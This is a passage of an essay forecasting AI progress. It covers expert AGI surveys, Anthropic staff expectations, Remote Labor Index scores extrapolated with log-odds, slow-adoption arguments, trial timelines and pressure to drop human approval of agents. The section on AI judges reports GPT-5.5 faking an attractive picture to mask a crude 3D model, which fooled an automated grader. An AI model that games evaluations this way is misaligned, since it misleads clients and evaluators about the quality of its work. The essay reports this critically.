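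The panel also underestimated AI progress on software tasks. The evaluator METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would take to do the software tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. In a survey that began on 20 April 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest horizon at 80% success would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

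People who forecast AI full-time change their minds too. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that in 2025 three researchers at the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, moved their predicted dates for AGI later. In 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier.

These examples are too few and too hand-picked to give a reliable error rate. But they suggest that recent forecasts underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics and software, where a computer can often check the answer, and that some well-known forecasts predicted machines would take over whole jobs far too soon.

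### What the 2050 forecast means

The time-horizon forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. The institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It also asked them about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), using a very demanding definition. To qualify, a system must be on sale to businesses, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation.

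The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median year was 2050 for experts, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and 2047 for superforecasters.

These years make AGI seem closer than the experts expect, because they leave out the one-in-five chance that it won't arrive this century. Multiplying the probabilities by 0.8 to account for this gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. But they suggest that the typical expert thinks it slightly more likely than not that AGI won't have arrived by 2050.

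Under the definition, the date also depends on the occupation AI takes longest to master. Suppose AI beats top doctors, lawyers and analysts by 2030 but takes until 2050 to beat the best people in one remaining occupation. The correct answer would then be 2050, even though AI might have been making excellent treatment decisions for 20 years.

The institute asked when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, which is closer to an evidence date than asking directly when it will exist. Questions of this kind are easy to misreport. According to a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report after critics pointed out an error about how one question worked. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complained that the institute's summary of a different survey, from February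 2026, made superforecasters sound more "bullish" on AI than the full report did.

Other forecasters define their milestone by what a company would choose. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, predicts when there will be an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The update moved the project's dates slightly earlier. The definition reflects how valuable the AI would be, but a company could have such an AI and still require people to approve every important change.

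### Anthropic's staff and the public

The most optimistic answers come from people who build the systems. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic staff who responded expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* says that 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults answered in August. In a September poll of another 7,613 adults, the public's figure was 44%.

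| Expectation for 2030 | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of their own work that AI could do | 75% | 28% |
| AI could do at least 80% of their own work | Over half | 5% |

The bottom two rows cover only US workers, many of whom do physical or service jobs that a language model can't do from a computer.

TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that Anthropic staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can do now, even though the staff use better models. About a quarter of each group thought AI could already design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. They disagreed about how soon it would improve. Nine in ten staff expected AI to manage such a study by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Between 19% and 40% of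 the public, depending on the task, thought AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of staff.

Anthropic's staff see models before their release, so their view of the near future deserves some weight. But they work for a company whose value depends on what people expect of AI, and people who doubt that AI will improve quickly are less likely to take a job there. This doesn't make them wrong, but the 1,334 colleagues share an employer and much of the same information, so their forecasts can't be treated as independent.

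Their answer is also compatible with the expert panel's date of 2050. A system that made one great discovery in chemistry but remained a mediocre tax adviser would meet Anthropic's criterion but not the panel's.

People who use AI at work also expect rapid change. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) introduced a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, more than a third of whom expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most of their work within a year* adds that workers with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their tasks AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than first-year workers did. Perhaps senior people do more work that depends on judgement, or have spent less time with the tools.

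### Freelance projects at professional quality

Testing AI repeatedly on the same work gives better evidence of how fast it is improving than opinions do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built from 240 paid freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

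In one project, a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a stone with a different cut. The AI agent received the client's written brief, a photograph and a table of measurements, and had to produce a 3D model and realistic pictures in two colours of gold. Three people compared the agent's work with the professional's. The agent succeeded if most of them thought a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equally good. The index's main score, the *automation rate*, is the share of projects on which the agent succeeds.

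When the researchers released the index in October 2025, the best agent they tested succeeded at six projects, a score of 2.5%. It would have earned $1,720 of the $143,991 available, so it mostly succeeded at cheaper jobs. Reviewers often found incomplete or amateurish work, such as an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one.

By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, according to its leaderboard and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Early reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, gave 16.1%, but reviewers had then scored only 218 of the projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In one project, Fable 5 made an engagement ring that was much better than earlier attempts, but the claws holding the stone still looked carelessly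 made, and a client would have rejected it.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, which would be 99 of the 240 projects. Anthropic released the model on 9 November, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). This score is less well documented than the July ones, so it is worth checking how much any forecast depends on it.

### Extending the curve

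A straight line is a poor way to extend a percentage, because it would eventually pass 100%. Forecasters often use a *logistic curve* instead, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches 100%. Its basic quantity is the *log-odds*. If *p* is the share of projects the AI completes, then

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, because success and failure are equally common. On a logistic curve, the log-odds rise by the same amount every month.

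| Date | Best score | *p* / (1 − *p*) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | 2.5% | 0.026 | −3.66 |
| Early July 2026 | 15.8% | 0.188 | −1.67 |
| 9 November 2026 | 41.3% | 0.704 | −0.35 |

The log-odds rose by 3.31 in 12.3 months, or about 0.27 a month. A score of 90% has log-odds of 2.20, which is 2.55 above the November level. At 0.27 a month, the best agent would reach that score in nine or ten months, around the end of August 2027. A score of 99% has log-odds of 4.60, which the agent would reach after about 18 months, in May 2028.

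Leaving out the November score changes the result only slightly. The log-odds rose by about 0.24 a month between October and July, and extending that trend gives 90% in November 2027 and 99% in August 2028. The same trend gives about 34% for November 2026, so if 41.3% is correct, progress has been somewhat faster than the earlier scores implied.

### Why the curve could be wrong

This calculation uses only three data points, and the first depends on just six successes. It would give 90% in about eight months if the best agent in October 2025 had completed three projects instead of six, and in eleven months if it had completed nine.

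The agents' software and budgets also changed. Scale Labs' original set-up allowed $30 of computing per project. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would, so that the first agent could revise it. These changes drew more out of the models' existing abilities, but developers can't repeat the same gain every few months. If the changes doubled the odds of success, the remaining rise would be about 0.21 a month, which would put 90% a year away and 99% nearly two years away.

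The last projects may also be much harder than the earlier ones. The Center for AI Safety found that, in July, AI still couldn't do some tasks that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. If one project in five needs an ability that the current approach doesn't produce, the score will level off near 80%. A curve with that ceiling fits the three points almost as well as one that rises to 100%, so the points aren't enough to tell which is right.

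METR's time horizons may not help either. They assume that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. This holds well for coding, but the Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on its longer freelance projects. So a forecast that AI will soon handle day-long coding tasks doesn't show when it will handle a day's work in other fields.

Even a score of 99% would not show how well AI makes decisions with serious consequences. The researchers removed projects that required talking to the client or working in a team, and made sure that the brief and files contained enough information to do the job. People had therefore already settled much of what makes a decision open-ended. The client also sees the work before using it. A jeweller can reject the one bad ring design in 100 and ask for another, but a bad treatment plan may kill a patient before anyone notices the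 mistake.

I still take the trend seriously as evidence about ability. The projects were varied, complete pieces of work that people had paid for, and the best score rose more than sixfold in eight months, before anyone had tested Fable 5.2. Anyone who forecasts that AI will still fail at most such projects in 2030 now needs a specific reason why progress will stop.

### The case for slow adoption

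The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that better models won't change the economy as quickly as test scores suggest. Somebody has to turn a new method into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change around it. Each step has its own pace. For example, factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs arranged around steam power.

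Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. A shop can try a new chatbot and drop it within a week, but a hospital needs evidence before it lets software choose treatments, and complex models are hard to test. Hospitals can also be slow to give up a weaker system, as many were with the first version of the Epic sepsis model.

AI's test scores also tend to improve faster than its ability to do useful work, for reasons unrelated to regulation. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that tests favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the tests. Their colleague Anson Ho earlier tried to automate his own job and found that AI failed every task, but he forecast that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade.

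The main reply is that AI, unlike electricity, can help with its own adoption. An agent can write the software that connects a model to a hospital's records, or run the model on 10,000 old cases overnight. People also already have the phones and computers they need to use AI. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, estimates that the company is about 18 months ahead of the wider economy in using AI, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*. If the wider economy does catch up in that time, adoption will take much less time than it did for electric motors.

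That is probably far too fast for hospitals. Anthropic's employees have generous budgets for AI and get models early. Many of them also write code, which a company can usually test and undo, unlike surgery.

AI may also speed up testing less than it seems to. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its freelance projects and adjusted it until it matched human reviewers on older models. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human reviewers scored it at 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge could catch this only by inspecting the 3D file, which AI judges still do unreliably. The AI judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it can help developers choose which version to test properly, but a hospital can't rely on its scores to know how often that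 version fails.

Some delays come from what is being studied, and more computing can't shorten them. For example, a trial that measures whether patients are alive after a year takes at least a year. In 2024, Dario Amodei wrote that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. At an Anthropic event in June 2026, even he said he didn't expect this within the next two years, though he thought it might happen a decade from then, according to the Arabic-language newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

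### How much time do trials and staged approval add?

We can roughly estimate how long it will take for a system that chooses treatments for a dangerous illness. The trial described earlier, which could detect a fall in deaths from 10% to 8%, needs about 6,400 patients. If 20 hospitals each enrol 50 a month, recruitment takes a little over six months. The other figures below are guesses, with an acne treatment for comparison.

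| Step | Dangerous illness | Mild acne |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the trial and sign up clinics | 9 months | 2 months |
| Recruit patients | 6 months | 1 month |
| Follow the last patient | 6 months | 2 months |
| Analyse the results and get approval | 9 months | 1 month |
| Reduce supervision in stages | 12 months | 6 months |
| Total | 42 months | 12 months |

If AI halved the time for planning, analysis and approval, the total for the dangerous illness would fall from 42 months to 33. Recruitment depends on how many people fall ill, and the supervised stages are slow on purpose, because rare errors take time to appear.

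If a model able to make these decisions well arrives in August 2027, when the freelance curve reaches 90%, the system would get authority between May 2030 and February 2031 on these figures. August 2027 is a placeholder, because the index doesn't test medical decisions. A serious failure in the trial would delay authority, while a regulator could grant it sooner, during the trial, as Utah has done for renewals and acne.

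A hospital that waited 42 months would then be allowed to use a model that was three and a half years old. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about four months after Fable 5's July score. If every new version needed a full trial, patients would always get an old one. Regulators could instead require a full trial for the first version and a smaller check for each update, such as rerunning thousands of stored cases and having doctors review a random sample of new ones. The smaller check would be faster but would sometimes miss a new fault, so its size should depend on how much harm a mistake could do.

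### Decisions that need no approval

Most office decisions don't need a trial or a regulator's permission. A manager can let an agent decide on refunds, job adverts or suppliers by no longer checking its proposals. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that clients were already asking for AI in more kinds of work. AI-related projects also had larger budgets and more hours, so using AI doesn't necessarily mean hiring fewer people.

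Supervising AI takes time, which gives managers a strong reason to check less. Even at Anthropic, agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer or approve something, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* In a ten-hour session, an agent would work for only two hours, so doubling its speed would save one hour, while removing the waits would save eight.

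As models get faster, waiting for approval will take up an even larger share of the time a task takes, and companies will feel more pressure to drop approvals. Dropping them hardly matters for booking a meeting room. But where the law allows it, a company could just as easily drop them for hiring or credit, and the agent would then have authority over those decisions before anyone had measured how well it makes them.
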